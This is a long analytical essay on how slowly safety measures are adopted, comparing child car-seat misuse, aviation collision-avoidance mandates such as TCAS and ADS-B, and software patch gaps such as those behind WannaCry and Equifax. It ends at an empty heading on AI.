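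Many early laws applied only to parents or guardians, and some let very young children ride in lap belts. Even so, one analysis of fatal crashes from 1975 to 1994 estimated that the laws cut deaths among children up to five by 18 percent on average, according to *Child Passenger Safety State of Knowledge* (Passarge, Barlow and colleagues, 2026), a review for NHTSA. Laws for older children spread more slowly. In 2000, Washington State passed the first law on booster seats, which raise a child so that an adult belt fits. More than twenty years later, a few states still had no such law.

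### How many parents make mistakes

Surveys of misuse disagree widely. *Results of the National Child Restraint Use Special Study* (Greenwell, 2015) reports NHTSA's 2011 study, the only one of the four below with a nationally representative sample. Certified technicians inspected one child's seat in each of 4,167 vehicles at places such as day-care centres and fast-food restaurants. They found 94 percent of children up to eight in car seats or boosters, 4 percent in seat belts alone and 2 percent unrestrained. For *Child restraint misuse* (Schwebel, MacKay and colleagues, 2025), technicians went through a checklist with 1,477 drivers at seven research sites. The other two sets of figures come from a national database of checkpoints, where parents bring in their seats for inspection. *Child Passenger Safety Week 2025* (AAA, 2025) gives the results for 2024, and Michigan Public (2026) gives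 those for 2025.

| Source | Seats inspected | Sample | What counted as misuse | Share misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwell | 4,167 vehicles | Representative, boosters included | Errors that may reduce protection | 46% |
| Schwebel and colleagues | 1,477 | Research participants, no boosters | Any error on the checklist | 88% |
| AAA | 91,618 | Parents who came to a checkpoint | Incorrect installation or use | 67% |
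| Michigan Public | Almost 60,000 | Parents who came to a checkpoint | Any departure from the manufacturer's intentions | 74% |

Boosters account for part of the gap because they are easy to use. In the 2011 study, parents misused 61 percent of forward-facing seats but only 16 to 24 percent of boosters. Excluding boosters raises Greenwell's overall figure to about 58 percent.

Much of the remaining difference between estimates of incorrect installation comes from how it is defined. Schwebel and colleagues found that 85 percent of items were correct, but only 11.9 percent of seats had no errors. If a checklist had 13 independent items and parents got each one right 85 percent of the time, about 12 percent of seats would pass. With a longer checklist, even fewer would.

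The checkpoint figures cover only parents who chose to come. The rise from 67 to 74 percent is weak evidence that parents got worse, because the number of inspections fell by about a third and the mix of families may also have changed.

### What the mistakes do in a crash

The three most common errors at the 2024 checkpoints were a loosely installed seat, an unused tether (the strap that ties the top of a forward-facing seat to the car) and a loose harness. All three leave the child less distance in which to stop. A child held tightly to the car starts slowing down as soon as the front of the car begins to crumple, whereas a loosely held child keeps moving at the original speed and then stops more abruptly. Without a tether, the top of the seat also tips forward, so the child's head travels further and is more likely to hit something. Errors tend to occur together, and 68.7 percent of the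 seats with a harness error also had an installation error.

How much a misused seat protects a child depends on the error. NHTSA (1986) distinguished partial misuse, in which something still holds the child in the seat and the seat in the car, from gross misuse, in which the child flies out of the seat or the seat becomes a projectile. Partial misuse leaves substantial protection unless the crash is very severe, while gross misuse is about as dangerous as using no seat.

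A misuse rate of 46 or even 88 percent therefore does not mean that about the same share of children go unprotected. Child seats in passenger cars cut the risk of death in real crashes by 71 percent for infants and 54 percent for toddlers, and these figures include seats that were used incorrectly.

Leaving a child out of a car seat altogether is much more dangerous. Observers found fewer than 1 percent of infants unrestrained in 2021, but a quarter of the infants who died in crashes in 2020 were unrestrained. NHTSA estimates that car seat use among children up to 12 months old fell from 99.8 percent in 2021 to 95.9 percent in 2023. If that drop is real, the share of babies travelling without a car seat rose from one in 500 to about one in 24.

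### Why LATCH did not end the errors

Adult seat belts often hold child seats badly. In 1994 three-year-old Dana Hutchinson died in her safety seat because the car's front belt could not hold it without a special buckle. NHTSA called for an expert panel, including car and seat makers, which in June 1995 recommended anchors that did not rely on seat belts. The resulting system, LATCH (Lower Anchors and Tethers for Children), has two metal bars where the seat cushion meets the seat back and a third anchor for the tether. The lower anchors became compulsory in all new passenger vehicles in September 2002.

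Many parents did not use the new system. In 2011, only 48 percent of parents used the lower anchors and tether together when both the forward-facing seat and the car had all the parts. Among forward-facing seats installed without a tether, 97 percent were in a position that had a tether anchor, so a missing anchor was rarely the reason.

Earlier regulation may have contributed. In the mid-1980s NHTSA saw that parents were leaving tethers unattached and required seats to pass the crash test without them. This made sense, but according to Stewart it nearly eliminated tethers from new designs. They came back in 1999, when a stricter limit on head movement made them necessary again. By then many parents had probably never used one, and NHTSA's campaign to promote LATCH did not begin until 2008.

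LATCH also affects only how the seat attaches to the car. It does not tighten the harness, set the angle of a rear-facing seat or stop parents from moving a child to the next seat too early. The lower anchors have a weight limit, so parents of heavier children have to secure the car seat with the seat belt instead.

Lower anchors probably make installation easier. Schwebel and colleagues found 89 percent of items correct on rear-facing seats with lower anchors and 76.5 percent on forward-facing seats with belts. But the seats also faced different directions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the anchors.

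### What a hands-on check achieves

NHTSA began a national programme to certify child-seat technicians in 1997, and more than 22,000 people had qualified by 2002. A technician can correct a loose seat on the spot and show the parent how to do it. NHTSA's *Child Passenger Safety State of Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the review by Passarge and colleagues, concludes that training that includes hands-on practice appears to work better than leaflets or videos. Any kind of education works better when combined with enforcement or low-cost seats than it does alone.

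Few families have their car seats checked by an expert. In a 2021 survey that AAA cites, only one parent in five sought expert help. *Are mHealth Interventions to Improve Child Restraint System Installation of Value?* reports a survey in which 54.6 percent of respondents had first learned to install the seat from its manual. More than a third reinstalled a seat at least once a week, so a correct installation may last only a few days unless the parent has learned to repeat it.

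Parents also tend to have car seats checked early, when errors are less common. Technicians see about five times as many rear-facing seats as forward-facing ones, but in 2024 they found errors in 80.8 percent of forward-facing seats, compared with 65.5 percent of rear-facing ones. Car seat and booster use also drops as children grow. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 78 percent of three-year-olds injured in crashes from 2020 to 2024 were in a car seat or booster, compared with 45 percent of six-year-olds. Many children don't fit an adult belt until they are 10 to 12, so a family whose only check comes before the birth will still need about a decade of new seats and adjustments.

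## Aviation: equipment mandates that followed accidents

Airlines have few of the difficulties that parents have with car seats. Mechanics install the equipment, pilots train to use it, and the FAA can ground an aircraft that lacks required equipment. Because the NTSB doesn't write the rules, it has little reason to play down a fault in them after a crash. Even so, equipping the whole fleet has taken from 1 to 37 years after the accident that made the hazard obvious.

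### How a recommendation becomes a rule

NTSB investigators work out the probable cause of an accident, and the board votes on findings and recommendations. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the board approved 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to reply in writing and can refuse to adopt the recommendations.

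If the FAA agrees with an NTSB recommendation, it usually has to write a regulation. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, often consults a committee of airlines and manufacturers, and weighs the costs against the benefits. The final rule gives operators years to comply. The NTSB doesn't have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost, and this is a large part of why the two agencies disagree. The board grades the FAA's replies, but if the FAA refuses, only Congress can force it to act.

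Regulators can act very quickly when nobody has to install anything. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to keep helicopters off a stretch of their route along the Potomac while airliners were using the runway whose approach crossed it. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), testimony to Congress by the board's chairwoman, records that the FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later. The FAA had already restricted the airspace after the collision, so it had little left to decide.

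Progress on preventing blocked radio calls has been slow. Two people who transmit on the same frequency at once can block each other's calls, and in 1984 petitioners asked the FAA to require equipment that prevents this. The FAA issued a technical standard in 1994 but did not require anyone to use it, and only one manufacturer ever got a design approved. In 2012 the FAA announced that it would cancel the standard. It reversed that decision in July 2025 because, in the Washington collision, someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner.

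### TCAS: 1956 to 1993

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The hazard was obvious. Pilots avoided each other mainly by looking out of the window, which works badly because an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves in the other pilot's view. According to modelling that Homendy cites, when two aircraft close at 120 knots by day, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft does not reach 85 percent until 12 seconds before impact.

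Engineers spent almost two decades on unsuccessful collision-avoidance devices. Early designs required no equipment on the other aircraft but proved impractical. Later ones worked in staged encounters, but they required both aircraft to carry the same new equipment and would have raised constant false alarms around busy airports. In 1974 the FAA chose a system that used transponders, the radio units that many aircraft already carried to answer air traffic control radar. It became the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

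*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how TCAS works. Once a second, TCAS sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The time each reply takes gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply usually includes the altitude. TCAS then projects the other aircraft's path in a straight line. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. At 15 to 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by data link so that one climbs and the other descends. TCAS never tells pilots to turn, because its bearings are too inaccurate.

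A collision over San Diego in 1978, which killed 144 people, led the FAA to expand its collision avoidance programme. In August 1986, another collision killed 82 people over Cerritos, California. The following year Congress ordered the FAA to require a collision avoidance system on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1992, and later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. The first commercial units began flying in 1990.

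Most of the 37 years were spent developing the technology. Until 1974 there was no workable concept to require, and airlines had no product to install for another sixteen years. Some of that delay was probably avoidable, since the FAA found more resources after San Diego and could have done so earlier. Once the product was available, airlines needed only about four years to equip the fleet. Unlike the airbag rule, the law applied to aircraft already in service.

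The law requiring collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on passenger aircraft did not cover cargo planes. In the late 1990s, after two near collisions, the NTSB asked the FAA to require TCAS on large cargo planes. The cargo airlines' association preferred a newer technology, ADS-B, but the board's chairman objected that it had "no firm schedule or implementation plan", Flight International reported. He was right about the schedule, as the first American ADS-B requirement did not take effect until 2020. International rules had required a collision avoidance system on heavy turbine aircraft, including cargo planes, since January 2003.

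Kuchar and Drumm found that the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions among jet transports had fallen about tenfold since 1970, to one per 100 million flight hours. TCAS was in service for less than half of that period, and air traffic control also improved, so the drop doesn't show how much TCAS contributed. Collisions are also so rare that counting them can hardly reveal the effect of TCAS. By the rule used above for airbags, detecting a halving of the rate requires about 12 expected collisions, which would take 30 years at one per 100 million hours and roughly 40 million flight hours a year.

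TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet that was not transmitting collided over the Amazon, killing 154 people.

### Ground-proximity warning: 1974 to 2005

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots had not heard about it. This failure led to a confidential reporting system for near misses.

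In December 1974, the FAA required ground-proximity warning systems (GPWS) on large airliners and gave airlines about a year to install them. This was the fastest of the aviation mandates, mainly because the device already existed. The engineer Don Bateman had developed it after a series of similar crashes in the 1960s, and some airlines were already buying it. It was also simple. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below, and the system sounds an alarm if that height shrinks too fast.

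American airliners crashed into terrain much less often after 1975. But in the same years, air traffic controllers also got a radar alarm for aircraft flying too low, so the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) was probably not the only cause. Early GPWS units also gave many false alarms.

A ground proximity warning system detects terrain only directly below the aircraft, so it gives little warning of a steep mountain ahead. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 turned the wrong way on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before the plane hit a mountain. The pilots pulled up at once but did not retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and 159 people died.

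Bateman's team had already been working on a version of GPWS that compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and can warn pilots up to a minute ahead. Several airlines began installing it voluntarily. In March 2000, the FAA issued a rule requiring terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) on existing turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats by March 2005. The rule also covered many smaller aircraft that had never carried GPWS. The full delay was a little over nine years, with about four for rulemaking and five for installation, and the technology was ready for nearly all of that time.

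### ADS-B: the transmitter and the receiver

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second, along with its altitude and speed. With ADS-B In, an aircraft receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can show their positions on a display and warn the pilots aloud.

The FAA committed to ADS-B in September 2005. It proposed a rule for the broadcasting half in October 2007 and issued it in May 2010, with compliance required by 2020, according to Aviation Today's *Publication Of ADS-B Out Performance Rule Starts The Clock Toward 2020* (2010). Nearly ten of the fourteen years between the commitment and the deadline were lead time for compliance.

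Aircraft owners had a reason to resist the proposal, because a transmitter helps controllers and other pilots but shows its owner nothing new in the cockpit. AIN (2008) counted 101 positive comments and 1,271 "non-positive" ones, mostly from people who saw little benefit for the cost. A receiver does benefit its owner, but it is of limited use until most other aircraft broadcast.

The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008 (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*, 2026), but the 2010 rule did not address it. An FAA advisory committee then studied the question for 17 months and advised against a requirement. Its co-chair, Steve Brown of the business aviation association, called the technology "just not ready for prime-time" (Wood, *Committee recommends against requiring ADS-B In*, 2011). In its report to the FAA, the committee said it would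 be impossible to equip aircraft by 2020, partly because the technical standards for the main uses were unfinished.

The committee also blamed funding. The FAA's funding decision for 2012 had made it uncertain when the services would be available, so airlines could not make a business case for the equipment. The technology was immature partly because nobody had paid to finish developing it. Congress directed the FAA in 2012 to mandate ADS-B In, but two years later the agency was still not ready to do so.

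ADS-B became a reason to put off other measures. The NTSB complained to Congress that the FAA had only recently begun evaluating direct cockpit warnings of runway collisions, more than seven years after the NTSB had asked for them. Since 2007 the FAA had been saying that ADS-B would reduce such incidents.

After two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B warning equipment on air tours in busy areas. In November 2024, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time". The Washington collision happened about ten weeks later.

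### The collision of 29 January 2025

An American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was descending to land at Reagan National Airport at 8:48 p.m. when it hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. They collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot ceiling of the helicopter's route. Even a helicopter that kept to 200 feet along the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal path to the jet's runway.

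The FAA had plenty of warning. Airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 cases in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an airplane. The FAA had not used the radar data to track such encounters, and its officials later admitted missing the signs. The NTSB is independent and can demand the data after an accident, but the FAA has to look for hazards itself before one happens.

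The jet's TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the crash. It announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, but the airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. It never commanded a climb because TCAS withholds such commands below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers chose that limit to avoid false alarms near airports, given the technology of the time. In NTSB simulations, a newer system, ACAS X, that could issue commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

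ADS-B In would have warned the airline's pilots much earlier. In another simulation, they got a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, showing the helicopter straight ahead, low and three miles away, and a second alert at 35 seconds. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said the equipment would have saved all 67 lives. The NTSB's more cautious view, that it could have enabled the crew to act earlier, seems right, because both pilots were busy with a difficult turn at low altitude and the helicopter's lights were hard to tell from those of the city behind it.

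The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, probably because the installer had set its transponder incorrectly in 2023. The board found that this did not contribute to the crash, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and the jet had no ADS-B receiver. FAA ground stations also relay radar positions to aircraft that have a receiver.

The helicopter's pilots had a form of ADS-B In on tablets that could display traffic. In a simulation, the software raised an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots probably wore the tablets strapped to their thighs, below their normal line of sight, and the sound was not connected to their helmets. The NTSB thinks it unlikely that they were using the tablets to look for traffic while flying low at night. Having professional users therefore doesn't guarantee that nearly all the devices will be used, at least when they are add-ons.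 Since the accident, the main pilots' union has argued for receivers built into the flight deck.

### Two bills and a merger

Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025. It would require ADS-B In on aircraft that already need ADS-B Out, and narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting. The FAA would have two years to write the rule, and operators would have until 31 December 2031 to comply, according to Vertical Aviation International's *ROTOR Act advances following bipartisan committee approval* (2025). The Senate passed the bill on 17 December 2025.

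In February 2026 the House voted for the bill by 264 to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that 132 Republicans opposed it. Some opponents thought the equipment too expensive for airlines, and others called ADS-B an "emerging" technology, according to AVweb. The second objection was fair in 2011 but much weaker in 2026, when all non-exempt aircraft in busy airspace had been broadcasting for six years. It still applies to the helicopter version of ACAS X, which is not yet on sale.

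The military exemption was the harder problem. Under a 2018 agreement with the FAA, certain military aircraft could fly without broadcasting their positions, because anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow the signals. Congress then wrote that agreement into law. The rival House bill, the ALERT Act, gave the military more leeway and at first left the equipment standards to the FAA. The NTSB objected that the bill fell short of the board's recommendations. The House then strengthened the bill and passed it 396 to 10 on 14 April 2026, with the same deadline of 31 December 2031, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

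The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, helped shift the argument. It recommended that Army aircraft receive ADS-B traffic data in heavily built-up areas and broadcast around the busiest airports. On 17 November, leaders of the two transportation committees agreed in principle on the civilian provisions but left the military ones open (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

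On 7 December 2026, the four committees involved reached a final agreement on a bill, which keeps the name ROTOR Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it would require ADS-B In, end the exemption for routine military flights, and give the FAA a year to update its regulations on the exemption. Both chambers still had to pass it. The compliance date is likely to be the end of 2031, as in both earlier bills. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

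### Technology, cost and politics

| Device | Start of the clock | Rule or law | Deadline for existing aircraft | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPWS | Crash near Dulles, 1974 | 1974 | 1975 | 1 | Installation |
| TAWS | Cali crash, 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 9 | Rulemaking and lead time |
| ADS-B Out | FAA commitment, 2005 | 2010 | 2020 | 14 | Cost to owners, long lead time |
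| ADS-B In | NTSB recommendation, 2008 | None yet | 2031 (proposed) | 23 | Immature technology, then cost and politics |
| TCAS | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 1987 | 1993 | 37 | Immature technology |

The one-year figure for GPWS understates the delay because it counts from a time when the device was already on sale. Counting from the crashes that led Bateman to invent it would add several years.

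2020 is a reasonable point at which to divide the delay in deploying ADS-B In. Before then, the standards were unfinished for part of the time and many aircraft were not broadcasting. Since then, most of the delay has come from cost and the dispute over military flights, apart from the few years that airlines need to install any new equipment.

But a prompt rule in 2020 would probably not have saved the people on the Wichita flight. Airlines took about six years to comply with the TCAS law, and the same pace would have put the deadline in 2026. At that pace, the FAA would have had to issue a rule by early 2019, before the broadcasting requirement took effect, to have the receiver in every airliner by January 2025. The decisions that mattered came in the early 2010s, when the FAA did not fund the work its committee was waiting for.

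The cost objection is also stronger for airliners than it was for cars. Each year of delay in requiring airbags eventually led to more than 4,000 additional deaths, while collisions between airliners and other aircraft kill far fewer Americans than that over several decades. Supporters of the mandate can reply that Homendy's data show close calls near one airport every month, and that a single collision between two full airliners could kill several hundred people.

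## Software security: from available patch to installed patch

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy and can reach any connected computer within seconds. Most organisations still take weeks to install one on every machine that needs it, and many never finish. Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, which increases the danger to machines that don't have it yet. Cars and aircraft don't have this difficulty; for example, the FAA's rule on terrain warnings did not increase the danger from mountains.

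### What a patch tells attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. Usually the person who discovers it tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and releases it with a public announcement called the disclosure. Attackers may then start using the flaw before the people who run the software install the patch. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on the systems that need it.

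Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch existed, and an n-day if the first attack came after the patch.

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. The maker's announcement of the flaw also tells them which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is. Makers can't hide much of this information, since owners need it to decide what to install. Makers usually release the patch and the announcement together. In an older set of flaws described by Google Cloud, 59 percent got a patch on the day of disclosure.

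Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 published exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to the patches for those flaws. It found that 14 percent of the exploits came out before the patch, 23 percent within a week after it and 50 percent within a month. Researchers publish many exploits that criminals never use, so these figures don't measure attacks.

WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, fixed a serious flaw on 26 January 2017. To give sites time to update before attackers learned of the flaw, it waited about a week to announce it, and automatic updates reached most sites in that time. After the announcement, attackers defaced more than a million pages on sites that had not updated.

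### WannaCry and Equifax

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it for its own use. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a worm that used the flaw to copy itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. It scrambled people's files, displayed a demand for payment, and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

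In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected hospital computers ran Windows 7 and could have had the patch for free, although newspapers blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. The health service's IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they did.

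A patch for Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, came out on 7 March 2017. Two days later, security staff at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, told more than 400 employees to install it within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date, and the message did not reach the person responsible for an old system that handled consumer disputes. A scan the following week also missed that system. Attackers got into it on 13 May, 67 days after the patch came out, and took data on about 147 million people. Equifax noticed eleven weeks later, when staff replaced an expired certificate that had stopped a monitoring tool from reading network traffic.

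In both cases the earlier stages were complete. People knew about the hazard, had evidence that it was serious and had a free fix, and Equifax even had its own mandate to install it. Uptake failed, and in particular nobody knew which machines still lacked the fix.

### How long patches take now

The largest measurement comes from Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study in which the telecoms company pools data from security firms. It covers more than 13,000 organisations and counts only flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, kept by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

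| Known exploited flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed on any machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix on every machine | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Individual cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

The first two rows make patching look a bit worse than it is because they describe the end of the year. A flaw found in late December counts as unfixed even if the organisation patches it in January. The last row avoids this problem by following each case, meaning one flaw on one machine, over time. The data come from more than a billion records supplied by Qualys, a company that sells patching tools.

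Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure. This is compatible with the 43-day figure because the nine days apply to single cases, while the 43 days run until an organisation has fixed its last affected machine. If a company has 20 affected machines, and each has an even chance of getting the patch in any nine-day period, the median time to patch all 20 is about 44 days. Real cases have a longer tail than this, so fewer machines would be enough to produce the same gap.

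A worm can enter a network through a single unpatched computer, so the time taken to patch the last machine matters most. A company that took 43 days in 2017 would have finished before both WannaCry and the Equifax attack, but half of the companies whose patching time has been measured take longer.

Verizon and Qualys blame the delay on the volume of work. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the data covered about the same number of organisations. In every year, 60 to 70 percent of cases were still open after a week, and Verizon suggests that this may be a natural speed limit for patching. Abbasi concludes that extra staff or tools cannot close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells.

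The same data give some reason to doubt that. Organisations closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, a rise of nearly 60 percent. Their capacity grew quickly, though the workload grew by 78 percent. Scheduling probably limits patching in the first week more than capacity does, since many companies install patches on a fixed monthly schedule.

### Attacks that start before the patch

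Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, tracks the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 63 days for 2018 to 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, where a negative number means that the first known attack came, on average, before the patch.

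Patching remains useful despite this average, which covers only the small minority of published flaws that attackers are known to have used and is pulled down by zero-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google forum, reports that Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and that attackers had used 97 of them before a patch was available. If spies had secretly used a handful of flaws for a year before they were patched, the average would fall by several days, but nothing would change for an owner with a new patch to install.

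The other 41 flaws are a better guide to how much time that owner has to install a patch. CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 12 percent of them within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. An organisation that took 43 days to install each patch would have been open to attack through more than half of these flaws.

Installing a patch also helps against zero-days, because more attackers start exploiting the flaw after the patch is released. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the July 2025 patch, and three more start afterwards. The first groups to know about a secret flaw tend to save it for chosen targets.

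Attackers now most often break in by exploiting software flaws. Verizon found that exploited flaws started 31 percent of breaches in the year to October 2025, up from 20 percent, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a share of 32 percent in Mandiant's investigations.

### Deadlines for known exploited flaws

In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue by set dates. For new flaws, the deadline was usually two or three weeks after listing. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The order still seems to have had some effect. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet. Some of that difference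 would have existed without the order, because people already worry more about the listed flaws.

Most of the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data are not federal agencies and have no legal duty to follow the catalogue, so the 43 days don't show how well the deadlines work.

CISA (2026) replaced its approach on 10 June with a directive that puts high-risk flaws first and lets agencies defer the rest. It ranks flaws by whether the system faces the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists these four criteria in its notice. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, which is strictest for flaws that meet all four. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*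 that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch.

Ranking flaws makes sense if organisations can't fix them all, and Verizon's data support it. Of the 1,526 flaws in the catalogue in February 2026, about a third had seen no detectable attacks in the past year. The chance that attackers would return to a flaw fell by about half after 30 days without detectable attacks, and after a year it was no higher than for a flaw nobody had ever exploited. Age is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first, though. Nearly half of the flaws still under attack were attacked almost every day, and four-fifths of those dated from before 2024.

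### Why organisations wait

The best reason to wait is that patches sometimes break things. In 2002 Steve Beattie and colleagues modelled how this risk falls over time, as other users find the faults in bad patches, while the risk of being attacked rises. They put the best times to install a patch at 10 and 30 days after its release. In the 2023 figures, more than a quarter of the n-days that attackers used were in use within a week of the patch's release, so the same model would now favour a shorter wait, at least for systems on the internet.

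Many patches also need a restart, and a hospital or factory may have only a few hours a month when it can switch a system off. Large organisations therefore make changes at agreed times, after one person has assessed the flaw and another has approved the work. These steps are reasonable but can take weeks in total.

Other organisations don't know what software they have, and neither did Equifax. A list of computers is not enough to find a vulnerable component such as Struts, which can be inside a program bought or written years ago.

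Some machines cannot be patched. WannaCry infected over a thousand pieces of diagnostic equipment in English hospitals. Hospitals often depend on the manufacturer to update such equipment, and a scanner can stay in use for a decade after support for its operating system ends. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often run their makers' own operating systems, which the usual security tools don't support, so owners may not notice an intruder.

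Incentives make these delays worse. An IT department faces the consequences of a failed update the same morning, while a breach may never happen, and much of the harm from one falls on other people. Most of the 147 million people affected by the Equifax breach had never chosen to do business with the company.

### What shortens the gap

Automatic updates install patches without waiting for the user to decide. In a 2015 study, Antonio Nappa and colleagues followed patches for ten common Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. The median share of vulnerable computers already patched when an exploit came out was at most 14 percent. Patches reached users significantly faster when programs updated themselves. Like over-the-air recalls, automatic updates work only for software that its maker still supports.

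Hosted services spare customers from installing patches, because the provider runs the software and patches it once for everyone. The 2025 SharePoint attacks hit companies that ran their own servers, but Microsoft's hosted version was not vulnerable. Customers and their suppliers still have to set up accounts and permissions properly. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud systems. The share of breaches involving a third party rose from 30 to 48 percent in a year.

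Memory-safe code reduces the number of patches needed. Older languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and newer ones such as Rust mostly prevent this. Four of the five most common weaknesses among the catalogue's flaws are memory errors of this kind, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24 percent in 2024, although Google had left most of the old code in place. Leaving old code in place works partly because it has fewer undiscovered flaws than new code.

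### The update that disabled 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software watches computers for intruders, sent its Windows customers a faulty data file. The software tried to read past the end of its data, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, around forty times as many as WannaCry had infected. Many would not restart, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

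The CrowdStrike outage is the strongest evidence for people who prefer to wait and test, although waiting to update the program would not have helped the company's customers. They could stay a version or two behind, but that setting did not cover the data files describing new kinds of attack, which went to everyone at once.

A staged rollout, in which the maker sends an update to a small group first and watches for crashes before widening the release, would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those machines and paused for two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. The company has since begun to stage its data files as well. Staging delays protection for the last group, which matters if an attack is already under way, but a day-long rollout would still be about forty times faster than the 43-day median. Staging also depends on the fault appearing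 quickly in the first group, and a subtle error, unlike a crash, may not.

### AI on both sides in 2026

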